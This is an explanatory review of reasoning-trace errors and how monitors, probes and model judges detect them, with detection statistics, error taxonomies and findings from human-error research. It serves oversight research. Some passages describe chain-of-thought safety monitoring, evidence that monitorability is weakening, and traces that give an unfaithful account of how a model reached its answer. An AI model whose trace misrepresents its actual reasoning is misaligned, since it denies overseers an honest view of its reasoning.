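# Types of error in AI reasoning traces and which of them a monitor can detect

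## What is a reasoning trace, and what does a monitor look for in it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. In the trace, it may restate the question, plan an approach, do calculations and recheck a result. Working in stages often helps a model solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered at once. People and other programs can also read the trace and check it.

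*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's input and output into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that come with the question. The trace consists of steps, and a step is usually a sentence or line that asserts or computes something. Researchers have no settled rule for dividing a trace into steps. Some split it at blank lines, which can produce steps of very uneven size because models format their text differently.

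Take a small problem. Ana sells 12 boxes at £8 each and pays a £10 stall fee. Ben sells 9 boxes at £11 each and pays no fee. What is the difference between what they keep? A sound trace has four steps:

1. Ana takes 12 × 8 = 96.
2. After the fee she keeps 96 − 10 = 86.
3. Ben takes 9 × 11 = 99 and keeps all of it.
4. The difference is 99 − 86 = 13.

The answer is £13.

Real traces are longer and messier. In *REASONINGFLOW*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) marked up 30 of them by hand, from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, working on maths, physics and chemistry problems. The average trace had about 1,550 tokens (words or fragments of words) and 44 units of meaning. Only 43.9% of the units were reasoning in the narrow sense. The rest included planning (24.0%), facts (11.9%), restatements (11.5%) and reflection (4.9%). In one trace, the model calculates a frequency of 1,000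 Hz, writes "Wait, is that correct?", considers whether relativity complicates the problem, rechecks the formula and keeps its result. Such a doubt is not an error, but programs that score steps often mark both doubts and planning as errors.

### Who reads traces

Users read traces to decide whether to trust an answer. Graders read them to assess a model's work, either to compare models or to train them. Other models now do much of this reading. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess a trace. It may judge the whole trace, look for the first faulty step, or judge one step given the steps before it. A step-scoring model, which researchers call a process reward model, is usually a language model with a small extra component that gives each step a score. Developers use the scores to train models or to pick the best of several attempts.

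Safety monitors read traces for signs that a system is about to do something it should not. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend more investment in such monitoring, though they concede that it will miss some misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that the monitor is now commonly a language model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Their tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly predicts that chains of thought will become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

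The word "monitor" can refer to any of these readers. It means a person, model or program that reads a trace to flag faults in it. The faults need not involve bad intent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists plain mistakes first among the things an overseer may need to detect. Such a mistake can be as simple as a fee charged to the wrong stallholder or a minus sign dropped between two lines.

### Wrong answers, wrong steps and false accounts

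People often run together three faults: the final answer is wrong, a step is wrong, or the trace gives a false account of how the model reached its answer. Any of them can occur without the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose third side is 13 cm and whose perimeter is therefore 30 cm. Small changes to it separate the faults:

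- Only the answer is wrong: the trace runs correctly to 30, and the model then enters 13 as its answer.
- Only a step is wrong: the trace includes a false remark that every right triangle has sides of whole-number length, no later step uses the remark, and the sum still comes to 30.
- Only the account is false: the prompt contains a hint that the perimeter is 30, the model takes its answer from the hint, and the flawless calculation in the trace played no part.

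These errors can also occur together. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt with the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. A model may copy that total into its last step without mentioning the hint. The step, the answer and the model's account of how it got the answer are then all wrong.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) names two of these properties. It calls a trace valid if its steps are correct and consistent, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. A trace can therefore be faithful and wrong, as when a model relies on an incorrect sum. Barez and colleagues also require a faithful trace to be procedurally correct, and other writers use "faithful" to mean that a text agrees with its sources. Readers therefore have to check which property a "faithfulness score" measures.

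These faults call for different checks. Careful reading can expose a wrong step, but reading alone cannot expose a false account, since the text may contain no errors. To test for a false account, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the solution and seeing whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Four levels of access

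The errors a monitor can detect depend on the information it has besides the trace. It may have the original problem, an answer key, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes and generates text.

| The monitor has | What it can check in the stall trace | Who usually has this |
|---|---|---|
| The trace alone | Whether the sums are right and the steps agree with one another | Anyone who sees the text |
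| The trace and the problem | Whether Ana sold 12 boxes, and whether the fee was hers | Users, model judges, live monitors |
| The trace and an answer key | Whether 13 is the right answer | Graders, and developers during training |
| The trace and the activations | Whether the model's internal state resembles states that went with errors before | The developer, or anyone who runs a model with open weights |

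A reader who has only the trace can confirm every sum about the stall without knowing whether Ana was the one who owed the fee. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step grounded if it is true to the query. If a document in the query gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death and a step gives 1965, only a reader with the document can see the conflict. Some gaps are visible in the trace alone, such as Lee and Hockenmaier's example of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step has explained the 42. But a reader without the question still cannot tell whether the 42 came from it or has no source.

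The trace together with the problem is a natural input for monitors that work while a model is still writing. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor from an off-the-shelf language model. At each blank line in the trace, the monitor receives the problem and all the steps so far. It returns a verdict on the newest step, an error type, a quotation of the faulty words, an explanation and a confidence score. If the confidence passes a set threshold, the system stops the model mid-trace. The monitor's instructions are to judge only what the trace presents as a definite conclusion, not guesses or self-questioning.

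With an answer key, a grader can check the final answer without reading the steps. A key is rarely available in live use, because a person who had the answer would not need to ask. It is also a poor guide to whether the steps are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions with the errors marked, in which invalid traces with correct answers were common on hard problems, reaching 51.8% on the olympiad-level set. The models behind that figure are now old, but a grader who checks only the answer will pass any model's trace that reaches a correct answer through invalid steps.

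A model's activations may contain evidence that the text lacks. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one thing from those activations, such as whether the current step is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training a probe requires labeled examples, so someone must first find the errors in many traces or insert them. A planted error is one that experimenters insert into a sound trace, so that they know its type and location. Lack of access is a larger obstacle than labeling, because Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers of many frontier systems share neither the weights nor the activations, which leaves outside researchers with only the text.

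### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of faulty traces that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that it flags. Both rates can also be calculated per step. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every trace has a 100% detection rate but is useless.

Suppose 10 traces in a batch of 100 are faulty. One monitor flags 9 of the 10 faulty traces and 45 of the 90 sound ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 50%. One in six of its 54 flags is correct. A stricter monitor flags 6 of the faulty traces and 9 of the sound ones, for rates of 60% and 10%. It misses four faulty traces instead of one, but two in five of its flags are correct. Which monitor is better depends on how serious a missed fault is and how much time people have to check flags.

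The rarity of faults matters as much as the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. If a share p of the items is faulty, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, then the share of flags that are right is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used one set of logic problems in which only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. Among 10,000 such steps, 20 would be wrong, and a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 18 of them along with 998 sound steps.

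Long traces make this worse for a monitor that judges one step at a time. If each sound step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound trace of 44 steps has about a 59% chance of at least one flag. If the first flag halts the model, most sound traces of that length will not finish.

Published results do not always report both misses and false alarms. The best version of Wang and colleagues' monitor picked out the first faulty step in 84.88% of faulty traces, but they left measuring its false alarms on sound reasoning to future work. Without that measurement, we cannot tell whether the monitor would be tolerable in use. Misses are hard to count because nobody has a full list of the faults in live traffic. AISI had this problem with a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms, tested it on cases of cheating that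 people had found by hand, and treated the resulting count as a lower bound.

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags an item. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold the operator needs.

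Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to detect wrong steps in arithmetic problems from maps of the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It reached an AUROC of about 0.92, while none of the methods they compared it with scored above 0.76. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones.

A probe can also score an AUROC above 0.5 without detecting the errors themselves. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning traces, trained a probe that identified wrong steps with an AUROC of about 0.82. Another probe on the same activations distinguished early steps from late ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, and the error rate rose from 8.9% in the first fifth of a trace to 46.0% in the last. A probe that had learned only each step's position in the trace would therefore have beaten chance at identifying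 wrong steps, so the audit does not conclude that the model "knows" which of its steps are wrong.

A monitor's score also depends on which fault it is meant to detect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in chains of arithmetic, for instance by adding one to a result or multiplying it by ten, and trained linear probes to tell the corrupted chains from the clean ones. In all five model set-ups, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.98. When they used the same probes to predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, the scores fell to near chance.

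## How have researchers sorted the errors, and which sorting helps a monitor?

Researchers must define the kinds of error before they can measure how often a monitor detects each one. Several groups published taxonomies in 2025 and 2026, and DeltaBench, a collection of long traces in which people marked the errors, has its own categories. The taxonomies differ partly because the groups studied different tasks and sorted errors on different principles.

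### Sorting by appearance or by cause

Spreadsheet researchers were sorting errors long before anyone read reasoning traces. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, borrows a distinction from the human-error researchers Senders and Moray. A taxonomy can classify errors by what they look like, such as two swapped letters in typing, or by what caused them, as in the division into slips, lapses and mistakes. A taxonomy of causes is more useful if the theory behind it is sound, because researchers can use it to predict how often an error will happen, how often people will catch it and what would prevent it. But they usually have only the finished spreadsheet, which shows what an error looks like but not what caused it.

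Someone reading a trace has the same difficulty. Suppose a trace about the market stall gives £96 as the amount Ana keeps and omits any reference to her £10 fee. The model may have misread the question, lost the fee between one line and the next, or treated the fee as irrelevant, and the text would be the same in each case. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype, and points out that one phenotype can have several genotypes. One genotype can also produce several phenotypes. A model that misreads who owes the fee might leave it out of Ana's total, charge it to Ben, or do both.

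Panko argues that no taxonomy is best for every purpose. Designers need categories that separate errors by how to fix them, while courts need categories that help them assign responsibility. By the same reasoning, a developer deciding how to retrain a model would want to know what caused its errors. A monitor has to find errors by reading the trace, so it needs categories based on what is visible in the text and what the text has to be compared with.

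Most published taxonomies of trace errors mix descriptions of what is on the page, such as "calculation error", with guesses about how a wrong value got there, such as "input misread".

### Where the categories came from

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) to predict the output of 427 short Python programs without running them. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each program had 12 inputs, some ordinary, some at the limits of what the program accepts, and some invalid. The models made 20,496 predictions in total, with success rates from 85% to 98% depending on the model and the type of input. The task is convenient for studying errors because anyone can run the program to get the right output.

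Three of the researchers read the failed traces separately. They recorded where each trace first departed from what the program really does, and why the trace as a whole went wrong. The team then used a method called open card sorting, in which they treated each failed trace as a card, put similar cards together and named the piles. They ended up with nine categories:

- Computation errors, such as working out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9.
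- Indexing errors, such as taking the wrong item from a list or running a loop in the wrong direction.
- Control flow errors, where the trace misjudges whether a condition holds.
- Skipped statements, such as leaving out updates inside a loop.
- Misreported final output. One trace correctly reached "aaayyyaba" and then reported "aaayyyaab".
- Input misreads, such as getting the length of a string wrong.
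- Misevaluated built-in functions.
- Hallucinations, such as claiming that a program would time out when it would in fact finish.
- Lack of fact verification or logic following, where the trace accepts a claim without a necessary check.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied what happens when developers train a model on faulty traces, so they needed realistic errors that a program could plant. They read 30 traces with wrong answers from OLMo-2-1B, a very small open model working on grade-school word problems, and defined six types of error. A calculation error is wrong arithmetic, and an operator error is using the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A hallucination error introduces a number that is in neither the problem nor the earlier steps, while an operand error uses a number from the problem or the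 trace in the wrong place. The other two types are adding an unnecessary step and leaving out a critical one.

Two authors then applied the six types to 601 traces with wrong answers, and 93.51% fit at least one type. The figure comes from one small model on simple arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about long traces from current models. The planted errors are also narrower than the definitions of the types. To plant a forgotten step, the program deletes a number and its operator from an equation, which can turn 14 + 2 = 16 into 14 = 14. A model that forgets a step may not write such an odd equation, so a monitor that does well on the planted errors could still do badly on natural ones.

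People wrote both of those lists, but Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write theirs in *Reasoning Jury*. They first had a jury of four models examine traces from three open models attempting the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026. Each juror listed the faults it found, with the step, a quotation and a severity rating, and a moderator model combined the lists. A single model then read the jury's descriptions of the faults in batches, adding a category only when a fault fitted none of the existing ones. Finally, it merged near-duplicates and assigned every fault to a category. This produced eight broad categories with 56 subcategories.

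Most of the eight families resemble categories in the hand-built lists, but the self-monitoring family is largely new. Its seven subcategories mainly concern what a model does after an error. It may keep reasoning from a false premise, detect a bad result without finding the source, or leave two contradictory values unresolved. The family also includes errors that the model corrects before they spread. Misra and colleagues list self-correction as a topic for future work.

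Instead of starting from traces, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, merged the findings of earlier papers into five categories: overthinking, safety, knowledge errors, logical errors and formal errors. Formal errors include bad arithmetic and broken syntax. Overthinking and safety are not reasoning errors in the narrow sense. A model that overthinks, for example, can check the same sum four times and be right every time.

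The researchers tested their error-detection tool by having GPT-5.4 plant errors in clean traces, which people then reviewed. The reviewers kept an error only if it fit exactly one category and a reader could identify it from the trace alone. They discarded ambiguous cases, which left 130 traces. These rules give clear labels but remove many of the errors that would be hardest for a monitor to detect, including errors that a reader could identify only by seeing the question.

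Even on this filtered set, the tool's results varied widely by category. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it found 97.0% of the safety errors, 88.3% of the overthinking, 86.0% of the formal errors and 66.7% of the knowledge errors, but only 48.2% of the logical errors. The logical category includes both contradictions, which a reader can find by comparing two lines, and conclusions that do not follow, which require the reader to assess the argument. We cannot tell from a single rate for the whole category which of these the tool missed.

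### Why the frequencies differ

Abdollahi and colleagues sorted roughly 1,400 failures, of which about 48% were computation errors. Skipped statements and misreported outputs each made up about 8%. Wang, Singh and colleagues got a very different distribution when they applied their categories to 1,920 traces from another open model, Nemotron 3 Super. The jury found 3,384 faults, of which only 14% were errors of computation or algebra. The largest category was self-monitoring, with 1,132 faults (33%). In 927 of those, the model continued reasoning from a false premise without correcting it.

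Tracing a program by hand takes more routine arithmetic than most competition problems, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The counting rules also differ. Abdollahi and colleagues asked why each failed trace went wrong as a whole, whereas the jury could report several faults in one trace. Jurors also have standard instructions to mark any later step that builds on an error, which may have inflated the count of 927. Those traces are hard to interpret because each must also contain the original false premise, which could have come from a bad sum or a misread question. The category shows only that the model never went back to fix it.

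The frequencies of error types can shift even when the model and the categories stay the same. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) used one model to sort another model's wrong answers to competition problems in languages other than English, and native speakers checked the labels. When the model being studied reasoned in English, 47.6% of its errors were faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% were failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the language of the question, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%. A monitor's designer therefore cannot assume that frequencies from one setting hold in another.

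Common errors are not necessarily easy to repair. Abdollahi and colleagues tried to fix a sample of 439 computation errors. For each one, they ran a short Python expression for the operation the model had got wrong, then gave the model the right value and the correct part of its trace. This left 181 errors, which the team reports as a 58% success rate. In some of these cases the model failed to use the value properly, and in others it made a new error. The researchers had already located every error themselves, so the result shows how well a tool can repair errors but not whether a monitor can detect them.

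### Faulty traces with right answers

Abdollahi, Misra, Barua and their colleagues all sorted only traces with wrong answers. This collects errors efficiently, since a wrong answer guarantees that something went wrong, but it misses every trace in which the error did not affect the answer.

An example from Zhang and colleagues has two such errors. The problem is to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. In the doctored trace, one step evaluates an integral as 1/4 when it should be 1/8. A later step misstates a formula and gets 3/8 instead of 3/4. The trace nevertheless ends with the correct answer, 1/4.

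Traces that reach the right answer despite faulty reasoning were common in ProcessBench, and the jury's results suggest that they are still common with a newer model. The jury found at least one fault in 877 of the 1,920 Nemotron traces, and 505 of those 877 had the right answer. A study that looked only at wrong answers would have discarded 58% of the flagged traces. Some of the flags are surely false alarms. On a separate set of solutions that people had marked, a jury of the same four models plus a fifth was right about roughly 80% of the steps it flagged. Traces with right answers also had fewer faults, about one each, compared with nearly five in traces with wrong answers. Still, a study of only wrong answers would miss most of the errors that a model recovers from, because a model that recovers usually gets the answer right.

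### Would two people sort the errors alike?

A taxonomy is reliable if different people put the same error in the same category. Panko calls a taxonomy that cannot pass this test "a failed taxonomy". He gives 90% agreement as the usual goal and says 70% may be enough to publish an exploratory study.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one category dominates. If two raters each label 80% of errors "computation" and 20% "other" at random, they will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. If these raters agreed on 70% of errors, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

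Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson tested their own taxonomy in a 1997 experiment. Each classified the same 209 spreadsheet errors as mechanical errors, logic errors or omissions. They disagreed about only one error, made by three participants who added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one. Both could see what the participants had done, so their disagreement was about the cause.

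The taxonomies of trace errors have weaker support. Abdollahi et al. and Misra et al. settled difficult cases by discussion and do not report how often the raters disagreed beforehand. Zhang et al. avoided the problem by discarding ambiguous cases. Wang, Singh et al. say that nobody has validated their taxonomy and that a second run could produce different categories.

One of the taxonomy's examples suggests that its categories overlap. A trace contains the overly strong claim that a certain kind of set cannot contain consecutive numbers, and the next step gives the correct rule that it cannot contain three in a row. The taxonomy has a subcategory for errors that a model corrects before they spread, but it lists this one under unproven assumptions.

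### Sorting by what the error leaves in the text

A monitor can work with simpler categories, based on what an error leaves for a reader to find. There are five possibilities:

- A statement that conflicts with its source. This is a binding error, in which the trace attaches a value, property or role to the wrong entity or variable. Charging the stall fee to Ben is an example. To catch it, the monitor has to compare the statement with the question or an earlier step.
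- An absence. This is an omission, either a dropped term or a skipped step. There may be no false sentence to flag, so the monitor has to know what should have been there.
- A claim without support. This is an unjustified leap. The claim is on the page, and the monitor has to judge whether the earlier steps establish it.
- A doubt without a resolution. This is an abandoned reflection, as when a trace asks "Wait, who pays the fee?" and moves on. The monitor can see the doubt but has to check whether any later step settles it.
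- Nothing. The text reads as sound, and the fault lies in how it relates to the model's computation, for instance because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the steps.

This scheme combines several sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole or measured how well raters agree when they use it. The table gives the closest match in this scheme for each of the main published categories.

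| What the error leaves | Abdollahi and colleagues | Wang, Singh and colleagues | Misra and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conflict with the source (binding error) | Input misread; some indexing errors; misreported final output | Misreading given conditions; misusing a given or computed value | Operand error | Some logical errors |
| An absence (omission) | Skipped statements | Omitting stated constraints; missing cases | Forget step error | No clear match |
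| A claim without support (unjustified leap) | Lack of fact verification; some hallucinations | Unproven assumptions; answer asserted without derivation | Hallucination error | Some logical errors |
| A doubt without a resolution (abandoned reflection) | No match | Failure to diagnose a detected error; contradictory values left unresolved | No match | No match |
| Nothing | No match | No match | No match | Excluded by the reviewers' rules |
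| Outside the five classes | Computation errors; misevaluated functions | Numerical errors; false mathematical claims | Calculation, operator and add step errors | Formal and knowledge errors; overthinking; safety |

Some of these matches are only approximate. For example, a misreported output conflicts with an earlier line, but the wrong string may not belong to any other variable. Names are also unreliable guides. Panko uses "omission" for a requirement left out of a spreadsheet, which a reader is unlikely to discover by reading it. Another spreadsheet taxonomy uses the same word for a formula that points to a blank cell, which anyone can see.

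The last row of the table contains a large share of all errors, including just over half of the failures on the Python programs. Plain miscalculations fall outside the five classes because a monitor can find them from the line alone, by redoing the sum. False facts fall outside because a monitor needs knowledge from elsewhere to find them. The row for errors that leave no sign in the text is empty because all four teams identified errors by what the text contained, so their methods could not find such errors.

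An error can also belong to two classes. In one of the Python tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet had to predict what a program that finds a number's largest prime factor would return for 13,195. The trace stopped at 2,639, which divides 13,195 but is not prime (it equals 7 × 13 × 29). The correct output was 29. Abdollahi and colleagues classified this error as lack of fact verification. It is an omission, because the trace contains no check of whether 2,639 is prime, and also an unjustified leap, because the trace gives 2,639 as the answer without justification.

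The wording of the trace affects how hard such an error is to catch. A monitor can check the claim that 2,639 is prime if it appears in the trace, but if primality is never mentioned, the monitor has to detect that a test is missing. Raters can record both labels, as Misra and colleagues did when a trace fit more than one of their types.

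## What does research on human error say about which errors get caught?

Psychologists have studied for decades which errors students, pilots, nurses and control-room crews catch. In several of these settings, people missed some kinds of error far more often than others. The results suggest which errors a monitor might miss in a reasoning trace, although many of the studies concern people catching their own errors, while a monitor checks work it didn't produce.

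### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sort errors by the stage at which an action goes wrong. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, use coffee-making to illustrate the three types. A slip is a sound plan badly carried out, as when someone who means to fill the machine with water pours in milk. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting that the coffee is ready. A mistake is a faulty plan. Someone who boils the water before putting it in the machine does what they meant to do but is wrong about how to make coffee.

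The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted behaviour into three levels by how much thought it takes. Someone trying to fix a lamp that won't light can err at any of them. At the skill level, people make practised movements with little attention, and the typical error is to press the wrong switch. At the rule level, they apply a learned rule, such as "if the lamp is dark, change the bulb", and may change the bulb when the power is out. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so they reason from what they know about electricity and may misunderstand an unfamiliar circuit. James Reason places slips and lapses at the skill level and mistakes at the other two.

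Omissions can fall under several types of error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason points out that a person may never plan the necessary action, may forget it, may leave it out while acting, or may fail to notice its absence when checking. He argues that omissions are likely to be the most common errors because they can arise in so many ways.

Reason also separates errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or safe procedure. Misreading a speed limit is an error, but knowingly ignoring it is a violation. People who commit violations already know what they have done, so research on how people notice their own errors doesn't apply to them and is a poor guide to models that deliberately hide something.

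### How people notice their own errors

A person who accidentally pours milk into the coffee machine can notice at once, because the action conflicts with the intention. Someone who boils the water first, wrongly believing they should, is doing what they intended, so they discover the error only if the coffee turns out badly or someone points it out. When a person forgets to do something (a lapse), there may be no action to compare with the intention, so they usually discover it when something reminds them of what they meant to do.

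Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) used a diary study of nearly 600 errors to describe how people find them. People notice some errors through the action itself, as when typists feel a wrong keystroke without looking at the screen. They notice others through the outcome, as when someone tastes salt in their tea. In other cases a physical barrier, which Sellen calls a limiting function, stops the person from continuing. For example, someone with the wrong key cannot open the door.

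*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives percentages from Sellen's 1990 report on what appears to be the same diary study, with 75 participants. People noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome, 11.2% from the action and 7.6% through a limiting function, and another person had to step in for 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. A diary can include only errors that someone eventually noticed, so we can't tell from these figures how many went unnoticed.

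Blavier and colleagues, drawing on Sellen's work, give several requirements for detecting an error from its outcome. The person must expect a particular kind of result, be able to see the actual result, pay attention to it, and connect the surprise with something they did. An error that produces a plausible result fails the first requirement. In the market-stall problem, a trace that gives 12 × 8 as 960 ends with Ana £851 ahead of Ben, which is absurd for a stall selling £8 boxes. A trace that drops Ana's £10 fee ends with a plausible difference of £3 instead of the correct £13.

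Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people rely on implausible results to notice their errors. Their participants caught 25 of 56 errors while solving two statistics problems, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. The researchers also told ten of the participants to check each substep after completing it. This removed nine errors, but many of the checks were routine or superficial. Participants repeated a solution to check it only when the instructions prompted them to.

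### Why a rare error can survive as often as a common one

Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, measured how often each type of error occurred and how often people caught it. Sixteen students thought aloud as they solved two statistics problems and made 327 errors. Panko and Alexander both summarise the results, but their figures differ slightly. About 60% of the errors were execution errors, such as getting a sum wrong, and Panko reports that the students caught 83% of these. They caught 48% of solution-method errors and 25% of higher-level mathematical errors. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors, and the students caught none of them.

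To find out which errors remain in the finished work, we need to combine frequency with detection. Let p be the share of all errors that belong to a type, and d the share of that type that people catch. Then p(1 − d) is the share of all errors that are of this type and survive. Dividing by the total for all types gives the type's share of the surviving errors:

share of survivors for type i = p_i(1 − d_i) / Σ_j p_j(1 − d_j)

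The table uses Alexander's more exact frequencies and Panko's detection rates. It leaves out the 2% of errors that fit none of the four types.

| Type of error | Per 100 errors made | Caught | Left uncaught | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 62 | 83% | 10.5 | 31% |
| Solution method | 21 | 48% | 10.9 | 32% |
| Skipped step | 9 | 0% | 9.0 | 26% |
| Higher-level mathematics | 5 | 25% | 3.8 | 11% |

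The students made execution errors nearly seven times as often as they skipped steps. But out of every 100 errors of all types, about 10 were execution errors that went uncaught and 9 were skipped steps that went uncaught. Someone who read only the finished solutions could therefore conclude that the two types were about equally common.

Alexander gives higher detection rates than Panko, 87% for execution errors and 52% for solution-method errors. At those rates, only 8 of every 100 errors would be uncaught execution errors, fewer than the number of uncaught skipped steps. Her rates leave about 31% of all errors uncaught, which fits the overall detection rate of 69% that she reports better than the 34% left by Panko's rates. Under both sets of rates, skipped steps make up more than a quarter of the uncaught errors.

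The true rate at which students catch skipped steps could be somewhat above the observed zero, though it is probably far below the 83% for execution errors. Nine per cent of 327 is only about 29 skipped steps. If the students had a 10% chance of catching each one independently, they would still miss all 29 about one time in twenty.

Allwood also recorded what led students to detect each error. In what he called a direct error hypothesis, the student suddenly saw a particular error. In an error suspicion, something seemed wrong but the student could not yet say what. In a standard check, the student went back over the work without suspecting an error. By Alexander's account, direct hypotheses led to the detection of 64% of execution errors but only 23% of solution-method errors. Suspicions led to the detection of 22% of execution errors and 26% of solution-method errors, so students found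 slightly more wrong methods this way than by spotting them directly. Standard checks led to the detection of only 2% of execution errors and 5% of solution-method errors.

In a later experiment, people missed mistakes much more often than slips and lapses in only one of two conditions, and only when the mistakes were knowledge-based. Rizzo and colleagues (1987), whose results Alexander also reports, had 16 people solve problems with a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one condition they missed 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes. In the other they missed 5%, 6% and 32%, respectively. The study counted slips and lapses together, so it cannot show whether people missed lapses more often than slips.

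### What another person can catch

In 1984 David Woods reported that control-room crews readily caught their own execution errors but needed an outsider to catch a wrong diagnosis. Blavier and colleagues attribute this to fixation. Once operators have settled on an explanation of what is happening, they interpret new evidence in light of it, so they have trouble seeing that it is wrong. An outsider can see the error more easily because they haven't committed to that explanation.

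Observers may also catch different errors from those people catch in their own work. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and others in which observers noticed an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips. This reverses the usual order, which makes sense if people catch their own slips mainly because they know what they meant to do. An observer who sees a pilot set 3,000 feet cannot tell from the action alone that the pilot meant 8,000, but an expert observer can often recognise a bad plan. Expertise helped the observers in Doireau's study, as did seeing the error happen.

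Checking a finished spreadsheet is more like monitoring a trace. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that inspectors found an average of 60% of errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Detection rates differ widely by type of error. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rough rates of 85–99% for slips and lapses, 40–60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions and misunderstood requirements. In his paper on spreadsheet taxonomies, Panko argues that planning errors are likely to leave few if any "artifacts", or visible signs, in the finished spreadsheet, which helps explain the near-zero rate. If developers misread the requirements, every cell may correctly carry out the wrong plan. Panko therefore advises inspectors to examine the requirements and the design as well as the spreadsheet.

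Most inspection experiments used planted errors. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) instead used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made themselves. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 11 of the 16 execution errors (69%) and 39 of the 81 mistakes (48%). This is the order Panko expected and the opposite of Doireau's, but with only 16 execution errors, the gap could be due to chance.

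Two automated checking tools did far worse on the same spreadsheets, giving useful flags in only 5 of 970 opportunities. In an earlier study, which used 17 errors planted in a company's spreadsheet, the best tool scored 84%. Some of the difference is because the 2010 study tested only the tools' error flags, not their mapping features. Aurigemma and Panko also suspect that earlier researchers planted the kinds of error the tools were designed to find. The human inspectors did about as well on natural errors as inspectors in other studies did on planted ones.

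One experiment seems to contradict the claim that people rarely notice omissions. In a 2004 study that Aurigemma and Panko summarise, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and had 65 experienced users inspect it. They found 37% of the errors on average, but 58% of the users found the formula with a missing variable, the highest rate for any of the 15 errors. This is probably because inspectors could see that the formula was incomplete when they worked through it. If the developer has left out a whole requirement, there may be no formula to inspect.

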